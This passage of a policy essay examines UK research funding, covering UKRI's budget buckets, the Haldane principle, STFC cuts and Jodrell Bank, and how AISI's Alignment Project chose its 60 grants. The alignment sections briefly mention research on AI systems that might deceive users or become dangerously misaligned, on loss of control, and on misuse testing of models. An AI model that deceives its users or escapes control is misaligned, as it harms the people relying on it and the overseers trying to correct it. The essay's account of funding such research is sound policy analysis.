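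But nearly all of the real gain comes in the first year. From 2026–27 the money grows by about 2 per cent a year, which keeps pace with prices only if the Bank of England meets its inflation target. UKRI has also held back £43 million of the 2029–30 sum for "emerging priorities". The amounts assigned to the seven councils grow from £789 million to £823 million, or about 1.4 per cent a year. The budget of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the most likely funder of an unsolicited proposal on AI, rises from £292 million to £295 million. With inflation at 2 per cent, that is a real cut of about 5 per cent over the three years.

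Some of the increase also replaces other money. UKRI is phasing out several smaller university funds, worth about 3 per cent of the block grants, and plans to make up the loss through applicant-led grants.

Biologists have particular reason to object to the new figures, which Grove (2026), in *Will UKRI’s funding buckets shore up UK research’s sandcastle?*, compared with the councils' earlier plans. The Medical Research Council had planned to spend close to £200 million a year on discovery research and now has £113 million for applicant-led grants. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council had planned over £150 million and has £112 million. UKRI replied that funds shared between councils would cover the difference. If so, total funding for biologists may not fall, but those whose ideas fit none of the priority programmes could still lose a good deal of support.

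The curiosity-driven bucket as a whole is less well protected than applicant-led grants. Its budget falls in 2027–28, which UKRI attributes to moving some spending to other buckets. It then grows by only 1.6 per cent over two years, probably less than inflation. About 60 per cent of the bucket is block grants, which universities may spend on whatever they like, including applied research. Ben Johnson, a former ministerial adviser on science, called it "a massive fudge" to count all of this as curiosity-driven. Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, conceded much of the point, telling a Lords committee that "you had to put it somewhere".

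### The case for targeting

Liz Kendall, then science secretary, defended the new priorities on 24 November 2025 (*Liz Kendall’s speech at Innovation for Growth Summit*, 2025). She said that people in the 1960s and 1980s had "somewhat mischaracterised" the Haldane principle as requiring public research to have nothing to do with public policy. She proposed a middle ground in which £14 billion of UKRI's £38.6 billion would go to research that followed "wherever the science takes them", and about £8 billion to national priorities such as clean energy, defence and health. Times Higher Education's *Kendall* (2025) reported her remarks as a rejection of the charge that Labour had breached the principle.

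Kendall was largely right about the wording of the Willetts statement. It allows a government to have national priorities, and a fifth of the budget is not an excessive share to spend on them. But she rejected a version of the principle that recent governments had never held. She addressed Willetts's harder condition, that priorities must not crowd out a council's other work, only by citing the £14 billion. She described that sum as "entirely investigator-led work", although only £3.3 billion of it pays for applicant-led grants.

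Her main argument for concentrating funding came from sport. Britain won a single gold medal at the 1996 Olympics and finished second in the medal table in 2016, after funders gave the most money to the sports that performed best. She wanted research to do "fewer things better" too. The comparison works best where the government knows what it wants, such as cheaper clean energy. It is weaker for basic research, because a sports funder knows years ahead which events will award medals.

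Vallance made a stronger case, which he presented as a defence of basic research. He told the UK Parliament that funding for curiosity-driven work was the money "we must protect and grow", because such work creates opportunities 10 to 30 years later. If one budget pays for both basic research and urgent national needs, a minister can move money towards those needs with hardly anyone noticing. A published figure for basic research makes such a move visible.

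The Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) records a political argument made in March 2026. The Treasury would not keep paying £38.6 billion into one big pot that "goes wherever you want it to", so UKRI had to show what the public got for it. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, gave a practical example in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030*. Staff used to have to add up around a dozen sources of money to work out how much UKRI spent on AI.

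Vallance also appealed to the 1918 Haldane report's distinction between general research and the research that departments need. But Haldane's committee left the second kind with the departments, while Vallance's scheme puts much of it inside UKRI.

In the early 1980s, the research councils handled less than 15 per cent of the government's research spending, and departments handled most of the rest. The Thatcher and Major governments then withdrew from much applied research, and by 2015 the councils' share had grown to about a third (Richard Jones, *UK science policy in transition*, Soft Machines). Ministers who want applied research now have fewer places to get it, so they put the pressure on UKRI that they once put on departmental laboratories.

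### The case against

Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked Vallance at the same Lords hearing whether the government was taking more control over what kinds of research got funded. Vallance said it was doing so "very deliberately" through the buckets, that this was appropriate, and that experts would still choose the projects. Drayson complained that decisions between themes had become harder to follow. The new budget shows how much goes to AI but doesn't identify who weighed AI against life sciences.

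Jones called the reform the biggest upheaval in government research funding since the 1980s and described it to Grove as "much more hands-on, state-led". He thinks that elected governments may legitimately set broad aims, and that economic stagnation and a more hostile world made some change inevitable. But he worries about who will inherit the system. He trusted Vallance, a distinguished scientist, to use the controls well, but was "less confident" about a future government.

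This is the best objection because it applies even if the current priorities are good. Vallance relies on a published figure to protect basic research, but a later minister could use the same figure to identify money to cut. He also promised growth only as the economy allowed. Salmon (2026), in *The future relationship between politics and research in the UK*, fears that the Treasury will never judge the time to be right, and that politicians will come to see applicant-led research as something to fund only in good years.

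Other critics doubted that the structure would work. John Womersley, a former head of the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), pointed out that heads of councils who also run priority programmes may have conflicting interests. He would rather have split UKRI into three bodies. Kirsty Grainger, a former UKRI official, asked how anyone would notice if a discipline's funding fell below what it needed to survive, since UKRI no longer adds up how much each discipline receives.

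The reform has outlasted the department that began it. *Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities* (Salmon, 2026) reports that McDonald, the new science minister, promised to build directly on Vallance's work.

### Pauses and cuts

Researchers first felt the change when three councils suspended some of their grant schemes in the winter of 2025–26. Vallance told the Lords that these were pauses, "not cuts". The biotechnology council was moving to a system without deadlines and the engineering council was opening one programme to other disciplines, and he said each needed only a few weeks. The Medical Research Council had held its last call in autumn 2025 and would not open another until May.

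A pause in funding can do the same damage as a cut to a laboratory that employs people on fixed-term contracts. Mark Hanson, a biologist at the University of Exeter, told Grove that many groups relied on both curiosity-driven and strategic schemes, and that stopping both at once left them with nowhere to apply. If an experienced researcher leaves before a successor arrives, the group loses skills that later funding does not restore.

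The worst trouble came at STFC, which funds particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics and runs large laboratories. In January 2026 it set out to save £162 million a year by 2029–30, with a 30 per cent cut in grants for physicists and astronomers. It asked research teams to model cuts of up to 60 per cent, an exercise that Vallance later called "pretty gruesome".

UKRI and STFC gave different explanations for the fall in grants. Michele Dougherty, STFC's head, linked it to the government's wish for more applied and targeted research. Chapman told MPs that the savings would have been necessary anyway because of energy bills, exchange rates and overambitious commitments. Vallance (2026) backed him in a letter they both signed in April, which said that UKRI had not "tensioned", or traded off, the new money for AI and quantum technology against physics.

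Both explanations can be true. Rising costs opened the gap, and the way UKRI divided its budget determined who had to close it. Vallance told the Lords that other councils had absorbed STFC's overspending in earlier years. He wanted that to stop, which is reasonable, since it took money from biology and engineering to pay for telescopes. But the claim that nobody traded physics off against AI should not reassure physicists much, because separate budgets meant that nobody had to ask whether the last £10 million for AI would do more good than the first £10 million cut from astronomy.

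UKRI's table shows STFC's applicant-led funding rising from £83 million to £90 million over the period. Astronomy could still shrink even with these grants protected, because astronomers also depend on telescopes and subscriptions funded from other budget lines.

The council then missed the international deadline for offering posts to young theoretical physicists, and Chapman accepted responsibility. The April letter included a promise to keep at least as many postdoctoral researchers in these fields as in 2025–26. That baseline was modest because STFC had already cut new grants by 15 per cent in cash terms that year.

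By September the union Prospect was warning that the cuts had put hundreds of jobs at risk, and Steve Rotheram, the mayor of the Liverpool City Region, had called for a pause. In November, astronomers and physicists warned of a "spiral of decline" in universities, as Times Higher Education's *UKRI's 'move fast and break things' attitude 'damaging system'* (2026) reported. They said UKRI's haste had wrecked a funding system that took decades to build. The complaint came from the fields that lost most, and much of the damage was still a forecast, but ministers had promised these researchers that curiosity-driven work was safe.

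### The prime minister and the telescope

One of the planned savings was STFC's support for e-MERLIN, a network of radio telescopes that the University of Manchester operates from the Jodrell Bank observatory in Cheshire. On 1 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, told the Commons that there must be a way to save Jodrell Bank. He added: "I give a commitment today, at this despatch box, we will find it."

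He did not say what saving it would involve. Nine days later a government spokeswoman in the Lords, Baroness Ramsey, confirmed that e-MERLIN's funding would end in March 2028, after an "evidence-based prioritisation process" (Hansard's *Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026)). She pointed instead to £327 million for the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio observatory with its headquarters at Jodrell Bank. In October the university was still seeking other income, according to Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026).

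Under the Willetts text, whether Burnham would breach the Haldane principle by saving e-MERLIN depends on where the money comes from. The £2.8 million running costs of an existing network hardly count among the "long-term and large scale commitments of national significance" that the text leaves to ministers. If Burnham made STFC restore e-MERLIN from its existing budget, he would breach the principle by setting a council's priorities for it. If the government found extra money to keep the site open as national heritage, it would not breach the principle, which does not cover heritage spending. So far the pledge has not overturned the council's decision, and Burnham has not breached the principle.

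People disagree about rescuing Jodrell Bank partly because much of the public sees it as a national monument, which a prime minister is entitled to save, while astronomers also see it as one instrument competing with others. In *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?* (2026), the astronomer who blogs as telescoper warned that unless STFC's total budget rose, the cut would fall on equally good science with less political support. He recalled that political intervention had already saved e-MERLIN in 2009, and thought this was no way to rank scientific projects. Many physicists still welcomed Burnham's pledge, but called the telescope "only one part of a much bigger picture" (Times Higher Education, *Burnham vows to save Jodrell Bank research following outcry*, 2026).

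Researchers had also raised no constitutional objection when Vallance endorsed the promise on postdoctoral posts. Strictly, that promise was a minister's commitment on how one council would spend its money, which the Willetts statement does not allow. Researchers seem more willing to invoke the principle when a minister takes money away than when a minister protects it.

### Research the Conservatives call "bizarre"

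In April 2026 Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the Conservative opposition, repeated a plan to take £2 billion a year from UKRI by cutting grants that the party called "wasteful" or "nonsense", and to spend the money on defence. CaSE (2026) calculated that the sum was more than 20 per cent of UKRI's budget. Julia Lopez, the shadow science secretary, replied that moving the money into a fund for technologies with both military and civilian uses was a redeployment and not a cut (CaSE's *Conservative Party plans highlight the shifting political landscape for UK R&D*).

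In September the Conservatives went further. They said that in government they would give UKRI "far clearer" guidance, with tighter rules on projects, and that the Haldane principle would not stop them from ending support for "bizarre" research, according to Times Higher Education's *Haldane won’t stop us defunding ‘bizarre’ research, Tories say* (2026).

Under Willetts's distinction, the plan's transfer of £2 billion from UKRI to defence is a strategic decision, though it may be a bad one, while its refusal to fund a particular grant because a minister finds it bizarre is a project decision. A rule against a kind of research could be either. Ministers would be setting a priority if they told UKRI to spend less on a whole discipline, but they would be choosing projects indirectly if they started from a list of embarrassing grants and wrote a rule to exclude them.

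Supporters of such rules can argue that taxpayers deserve a say in what they pay for, and that peer reviewers, who come from the same disciplines as the applicants, are unlikely to give them one. Opponents can answer that an absurd-sounding title is poor evidence about the work. They disagree over whether public acceptability is part of a project's quality or part of the strategy.

The party's description of its plan does not match the figures. Applicant-led grants in all subjects total £815 million in 2026–27, of which the two councils for the arts, humanities and social sciences have £105 million. Cancelling every applicant-led grant would save less than half of the £2 billion, so most of the saving would have to come from spending that few people would call bizarre: university block grants, support for companies, facilities or the government's own priority programmes.

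Jones saw the original plan as the end of two decades of agreement between the parties on science funding (Soft Machines' *Winds of change for UK science policy*). The plan also makes his warning about future governments less hypothetical, because the same system would carry out Labour's priorities and the Conservatives' "far clearer strategic objectives". Salmon thinks relations between ministers and researchers are fairly healthy, and he partly credits successive secretaries of state for declining to overrule funding decisions. He also says the arrangement depends on goodwill.

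### How a budget can settle a project

According to the official account, no minister chose to end e-MERLIN. UKRI's executive committee makes the final decision on STFC's budget, after advice from the council and its scientific boards. But decisions made higher up had already ruled out many of the alternatives. The government had fixed UKRI's total budget and what it could be spent on. STFC could not quickly cut its energy bills or international subscriptions, and UKRI and Vallance had promised to protect postdoctoral posts. This left the experts to choose mostly among the remaining telescopes, experiments and grants.

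They did have a choice about e-MERLIN, since £2.8 million is less than 2 per cent of the savings STFC needed. The budget made it almost certain that some good projects would end, and left the experts to decide which ones.

When some costs are fixed, a budget cut can reduce research by a much larger percentage than the cut itself. Vallance and Chapman explained in their letter that the 15 per cent reduction in STFC's new grants reduced theoretical physics by more than that, because part of the money supports an institute whose costs stay the same. Once they allowed for this and for rising university costs, a 2025 grant round would have paid for 25 postdoctoral researchers, 39 per cent fewer than the 41 STFC initially funded in 2022. A minister who approved the 15 per cent cut could still truthfully say that peer reviewers had chosen all 25.

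By contrast, a growing budget gives experts more choice. The AI programme's money for government priorities nearly triples in three years, and because the subject is so broad, the people running it will have more proposals to choose from each year. How much choice a budget decision leaves to experts therefore depends on how many good projects could fit within it, but the only test in the Willetts statement is whether a minister named the project.

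## How did the Alignment Project choose its first projects?

AISI opened the Alignment Project to researchers worldwide in July 2025 and announced grants for 60 projects seven months later. The fund is the closest public test so far of whether a government can set the direction of alignment research and leave the choice of projects to experts. AISI published its selection procedure in advance, so outsiders can see who was supposed to make each decision.

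### Who paid for it

The fund began with a little over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). That was about $20 million, a large sum for the field. The news site Transformer estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. A researcher whom AISI turned down therefore had few other places to ask for similar sums.

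By February 2026, six more backers had joined, adding £12 million and raising the total to £27 million (AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 2026).

| Type of backer | From July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | AISI; Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research; UKRI; ARIA | Australian AI Safety Institute |
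| Companies | Amazon Web Services (up to £5m in computing credits); Anthropic | OpenAI (£5.6m); Microsoft |
| Charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

The official announcements give amounts for only two contributions, from Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. If Amazon's credits count towards the £27 million, those two companies supplied up to £10.6 million, or nearly two-fifths of the fund. The announcements do not state AISI's own contribution, so they do not show how much of the fund is public money.

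### From 800 applications to 60

The table follows the steps in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Some details come from *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's answers to applicants' questions.

| Step | Who decides | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | AISI's researchers, with guidance from an advisory board | Strategic |
| Eligibility | AISI's project staff | Project-level, under fixed rules |
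| Expression of interest | AISI's Research Sponsors | Both |
| Full application | The applicant, with advice from a Research Sponsor | Both |
| Final assessment | A panel independent of the sponsors, which makes recommendations | Project-level |
| Award | A Selection Board Panel | Project-level |
| Extra scoring | Any funder that wants to do it | Both |

AISI set the fund's research priorities before anyone applied. It posed two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Under these it listed narrower priority areas. When it introduced the list on the online forum LessWrong, AISI wrote that it had "deliberately focused" on areas that AI safety researchers underrate. It added that it had described some areas in more detail than others largely because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on them.

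Universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country could apply, subject to checks on their finances and fraud risk. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, so most PhD students could take part in a project but not lead it.

Every applicant then sent an expression of interest. It allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would produce and when, and 200 on the budget, along with five earlier pieces of relevant work. AISI's Research Sponsors, who play the same part here as at the Challenge Fund, reviewed these short proposals against five criteria:

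- *Relevance*: the project fits the fund's aims, and preferably one of its priority areas.
- *Feasibility*: the plan is realistic for the time and money requested.
- *Innovation*: the work goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
- *Actionability*: the project has clear outputs and a way for others to use them.
- *Capacity*: the team has the skills and record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

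An application had to pass all five criteria, so even a scientifically excellent proposal could fail on relevance alone if AISI thought the problem it addressed was unimportant.

The sponsors' review was also by far the most selective step. More than 800 groups applied, and about one in eight (101) reached the shortlist. The final panel and board then accepted 60 of those. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came before the independent panel saw any applications, though some of those applicants may have failed the eligibility checks rather than the scientific review.

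AISI had planned to finish this first review in a week. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the guidance gave 17 September as the date for results. If all 800 applicants used their full word allowance, the reviewers had nearly a million words to read. They could start on applications that arrived early, and AISI set the timetable before it knew how many people would apply. Still, reviewers who have a few minutes for each proposal are likely to rely on their existing views of which approaches are promising.

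Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether the sponsors thought their method was weak or their problem was unimportant. Rejecting a project because its problem was unimportant would be a judgement about strategy, which would affect everyone working on that problem and not just one project.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to write a full application with help from an assigned Research Sponsor. AISI told applicants that sponsors would help them clarify their objectives and match the budget to the work, comment on methods and risks, and do a final check before submission. It later described this help as sharpening each project's "theory of change, execution plan and budgets". A theory of change is the applicant's account of how the work would lead to safer AI.

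Some of this advice is purely technical, such as pointing out that an experiment needs a better comparison group. But a sponsor who advises on the theory of change, for example by suggesting a new reason why the project matters, may also be moving the project towards AISI's agenda. Applicants could send concerns about a sponsor to the fund's mailbox, but they had an incentive to accept suggestions from the institute they were asking for money.

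Sponsors had to leave the process once the applicant submitted the proposal, and they could not tell applicants the result. AISI kept them off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it funded. The final panel made recommendations, and the Selection Board Panel made the decisions. AISI later referred to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which are presumably the same two bodies. The guidance does not name the members of either body. It requires the final panel to be independent of the sponsors, but does not require it to be independent of AISI.

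AISI had planned to notify applicants by 19 November but announced the awards in February 2026. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33, so the new backers may have nearly doubled the number of winners. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded cannot know whether the panel thought their projects too weak or the money ran out.

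### How a research council would have done it

At the Alignment Project, AISI's own scientists judged the short proposals and then helped improve the ones they liked. Research councils, by contrast, normally leave scientific judgement to outside reviewers, who see only finished proposals.

A research council running a targeted call also rejects good proposals that are off the subject, so the two systems differ less on relevance than they may seem to. Unlike AISI's scientists, however, the officials who write the call do not usually research the subject themselves, so they have less personal stake in which approach succeeds.

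Ministers have no role at any step of the published procedure, and experts evaluated every proposal, so the fund followed the Haldane principle without being bound by it. However, the fund did not separate the experts who set the strategy from the experts who chose the projects. The principle does not cover that separation because, under it, ministers are expected to take the strategic decisions.

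AISI's arrangement has an advantage over a council's. Someone has to judge whether a theorem about, say, the limits of machine learning would help make an AI system safe. A panel of good mathematicians might not know, but the people who wrote the agenda know what they were hoping for. However, they are less likely to notice if the agenda has the wrong goals.

AISI also let foreign universities compete for Alignment Project funding on the same terms as British ones, whereas a British research council could mostly fund only institutions in Britain.

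### What AISI chose

The roughly 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners were in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). This may reflect where experienced researchers work, since AISI warned people without a record in the field that they were less likely to be approved. The winners' disciplines included mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

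AISI described three of the projects. One comes from LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own goals) as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives its users. The system also tracks where web information came from and how far to trust it.

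The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead another project. They work on mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives can lead self-interested parties to act in a desired way. They will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. They also plan to study what happens when designers choose what a system remembers, since an AI system, unlike a person, can be made to forget something.

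At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce capable models, but researchers cannot predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative whose results follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and find out whether researchers can use that predictability to steer training towards safer models.

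Stanford has at least two more of the 60 grants, as its department of management science and engineering reported in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a project on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

Most of these people are best known for work in other subjects, which is some evidence against the fear that AISI would fund only a small circle of alignment researchers who already agreed with it. The evidence is not strong, because AISI picked its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, and universities publicise their own staff. The quality of the research is also still hard to judge, since AISI's *How to apply* gives an expected project length of 6 to 24 months.

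### What a company could influence

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its £5.6 million grant did not create or influence the selection process, and that it increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that AISI could fund. The timing supports this, because shortlisted applicants' full proposals were due by October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution. The same argument does not apply to Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which backed the project from the first day.

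The published rules gave funders more discretion than OpenAI says it used. Under the application guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". The guidance does not state those criteria, or what happens if a funder's scores conflict with the panel's. A company could decline to pay for a project likely to embarrass it, leaving AISI to fund the project with public money. One such refusal would do little harm, but if every company paid only for its favourites, public money would go to whatever was left, and the companies would have affected how AISI spent its own share. Nothing published suggests that any company did this.

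Company funding could have more influence after a grant is awarded than before. AISI uses a standard grant agreement, but other funders may set their own terms. When applicants asked whether they would need permission to publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would be decided case by case, "depending on the funding source and project type". If a researcher funded by an AI company found that the company's main safety method fails, her freedom to publish would depend on an agreement that outsiders have not seen.

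The source of the money could also affect how long a project lasted. In the same answers, AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it paid for directly, and 6 to 24 months for the fund's projects in general. Applicants pointed out that they would need time to recruit researchers, and AISI said it would not reject a strong proposal for that reason alone. Even so, a five-month grant suits an existing team much better than a new one.

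The terms were different again for companies, which could receive venture capital in exchange for a share in the business. Investors ordinarily want a return, but none of the five criteria concerns whether a project will make money. A start-up with a safety product it could sell was therefore not really competing for the same funds as a theorist whose proof had no buyer.

A company can also shape the field without scoring applications, if researchers take up the problems it suggests. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI encouraged applicants to look for ideas in the research lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Anthropic was a backer, and the head of Redwood sits on the advisory board. Still, it made sense to include these lists, because the three organisations employ many of the people who work on alignment.

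If the Alignment Project had refused OpenAI's money, it could have funded about 12 fewer projects at the average grant size. OpenAI also had a good argument for funding outside researchers, which was that the field needs "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the fund began, made a similar point in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He wrote that safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

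### The advisers and the rules on conflicts

The advisory board has seven members. Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The others are Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind.

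The advisory board's published role is strategic. AISI says on its website that the board guides the fund's "direction and research focus", and Schmidt Sciences, one of the backers, similarly referred to the fund's "strategy and vision". The guidance doesn't give the board a vote on applications, but it doesn't bar board members from the panels. AISI also told applicants that successful projects might receive support from its expert advisers.

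One advisory board member, Bengio, has a clear link to a funded project because he founded LawZero. There is no evidence that he took part in judging its application or that the reviewers favoured it. LawZero's project, Scientist AI, directly addresses the fund's second question, how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and could well have won funding without an advisory board.

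Advisers and funders have other ties. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted when the project launched, seven months before OpenAI became a backer. Schmidt Sciences has funded safety research by both Kolter and Bengio. In a field this small, an advisory board with no such ties would probably have to exclude most of the leading experts. The usual solution is to let people with ties serve and to publish rules on when they must step aside.

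AISI published very little of that kind. In its answers to applicants, it said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, "to ensure fair assessment". It barred sponsors from the final panel, but did not define a conflict, specify who must declare one or explain what would happen next. AISI may have stricter internal rules, but the lack of public ones is unfair to LawZero, which has no easy way to show that it won on merit. AISI could resolve this by publishing a short list of who withdrew from which decisions.

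### Why AISI works so closely with applicants

AISI wanted to bring new people into alignment research, so the guidance invited applications from experts in many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". A specialist in complexity theory, which studies how hard it is for computers to solve different problems, may have a result that would help people supervise powerful AI systems, but they may not know that anyone needs it. A month with an expert who knows what is needed could turn an irrelevant proposal, which an ordinary review panel would probably have rejected, into a useful one.

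Urgency was another reason. At the launch, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and argued that progress was too slow for the pace of AI development. If a research council rejects a promising but flawed proposal, the applicant may need a year to try again, whereas a sponsor can point out the flaw in a week.

AISI also expects to use some of the research it funds. On its grants page, AISI tells applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund that their research could inform its tests of real models and its policy advice. Contact with grantees continues after the award for the same reason, and at the Alignment Project it typically includes a monthly call with the sponsor.

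These are good reasons, and the choice of economists and physicists suggests that the method helps recruit newcomers. But newcomers are also the applicants least able to tell when a sponsor is wrong. A mathematician writing a first alignment proposal will mostly have to accept AISI's view of which problems matter, which an established alignment researcher could dispute. The method could therefore bring more techniques into the field while narrowing the range of opinions about what they are for. If AISI is wrong, many of the projects could then fail together, which is what OpenAI hoped outside research would prevent.

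AISI would, however, consider proposals outside its priority areas. Irving wrote that no single approach to alignment was very likely to work, which is an argument for backing people who disagree. A good measure of whether AISI followed that argument would be the number of the 60 projects that began as ideas its own team doubted, but the announcement of the awards doesn't include that number.

### The second round

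In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, and AISI repeated this on its website in March. The round did not open, and by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason there. The most likely one is that the people who had run the fund were leaving. Irving announced that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would continue to advise AISI. He then founded Resolution, a non-profit research organisation, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team and staff from the research group Timaeus. More AISI researchers were to join them. According to Resolution, its founders hope to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, several times the size of the Alignment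 Project. The break-up of AISI's parent department in July may also have made it harder to plan a new round.

In October the institute was still advertising for someone to lead work in its alignment team (*Current openings at AI Security Institute*). But with the departures it lost part of the expertise that justified giving its scientists such a large role in choosing projects. If Resolution applies for an AISI grant while Irving is an adviser there, the institute will also need a clearer rule on conflicts of interest than the one it published in 2025.

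A research council can run the same competition every year because it draws reviewers from a large pool and its staff don't need to be leading scientists. AISI's method requires enough specialists to advise roughly 100 applicants in a single month. In 2025, AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round. By February 2026, it had turned down more than 700 groups, and there was no later round for them to enter.

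## Why is the line between strategy and projects hard to draw in alignment research?

Many decisions preceded the grant for Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's work on optimisers, one of the 60 projects that the Alignment Project funded. Ministers set a research budget and gave some of it to AI safety. AISI committed part of its share to alignment, wrote a research agenda, opened a call for proposals and fixed the criteria. No one compared the Stanford proposal with its rivals until all this was done. The Haldane principle is clear about the budget and the grant, but most of these decisions came between the two.

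At each step, it helps to ask who knows enough to decide and who should have to defend the decision in public.

| Decision | Who knows enough to take it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total research budget | Ministers, with Treasury advice | Ministers, to Parliament |
| 2. AI safety or other AI research | Ministers, with scientific advice on the risks | Ministers, to Parliament |
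| 3. Alignment or misuse | Security officials know misuse and AI researchers know alignment, but few people know both | Ministers, with published reasons |
| 4. Research agenda | Alignment researchers, who disagree | The funder |
| 5. Scope of the call | The funder's scientific staff | The funder |
| 6. Criteria | Researchers for quality, likely users for usefulness | The funder |
| 7. Project | Specialists in the method | The review panel |

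Ministers can reasonably answer for the first two decisions because they know as much as anyone about what the country can afford and which risks voters will accept. Specialists can answer for the last because they can tell a sound experiment from a poor one. But Parliament can rarely question the people who understand the choices in between.

The UK government's AI package of October 2026 included £621 million of itemised spending, two-thirds of which went to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Ministers could not have learned from any scientific finding that two-thirds was the right share, because that depends on how much danger people will accept in return for faster growth or better public services.

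The choice between funding work on alignment and work on misuse is harder to classify as strategy or project selection. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving described risks ranging from familiar to speculative. Developers agree on how people trick a model into helping with biological weapons, and they have built defences that AISI can try to break. On the loss of control over AI systems, Irving found "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat and its details". A minister therefore has to weigh a harm that experts understand against a possibly much larger one that some of them doubt. This depends partly on values, but also on a technical view of what future AI systems will be able to do.

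The practical terms of a funding call can depend on a view of the science. AISI gave Alignment Project grants of £50,000 to £1 million, which suit a professor with a small group. Irving and his colleagues ran that fund, and within months of the awards several of them had decided that alignment theory needed a single large organisation. Resolution, the non-profit they founded, aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They argue that if separate groups share ideas only every six months, and superintelligent AI arrives in a few years, the groups will have very few chances to build on each other's work. A £1 million ceiling on grants rules out their approach, although few people would call the limit a scientific judgement.

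Criteria can have the same effect. AISI required every project to be "actionable", with outputs that others could use. It also wanted impossibility results, proofs that a method cannot work under stated conditions. Such a proof might save other researchers years of effort, but a reviewer who read "actionable" strictly could reject it because nobody can build anything with it.

### From safety to security

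Peter Kyle publicly made a decision of the third kind in February 2025, when he renamed the AI Safety Institute. Excluding bias was part of a wider change. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

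Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but that is hard to reconcile with its original remit. When it launched in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. Whether Kyle narrowed the institute's work or only its stated purpose, he excluded subjects that Sunak had wanted it to cover.

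In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models, including open ones, which anyone can download. He also left room for alignment research. Citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

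The new team quickly turned a minister's priority into projects. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, written after the change of name, lists criminal misuse among six areas of risk. Researchers assembled many requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement and put them to various models. Another model graded each answer as a refusal or by how substantially it helped. In the same document, AISI called it "uncertain which areas of criminality are most likely to be scaled through AI". Kyle had therefore created the team before its researchers knew which crimes deserved most attention. That order is sensible, because a minister can decide that crime matters and leave researchers to find out where AI makes it worse.

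The change also affected researchers outside government. Nineteen days after Kyle's announcement, AISI opened its Challenge Fund and asked for research that "aligns with AISI's remit". By changing the remit, Kyle had changed the scope of the call without changing its criteria. A researcher who wanted to study bias in recruitment software now had a much weaker case, however good her method. But she knew which minister was responsible, and her MP could question him about it.

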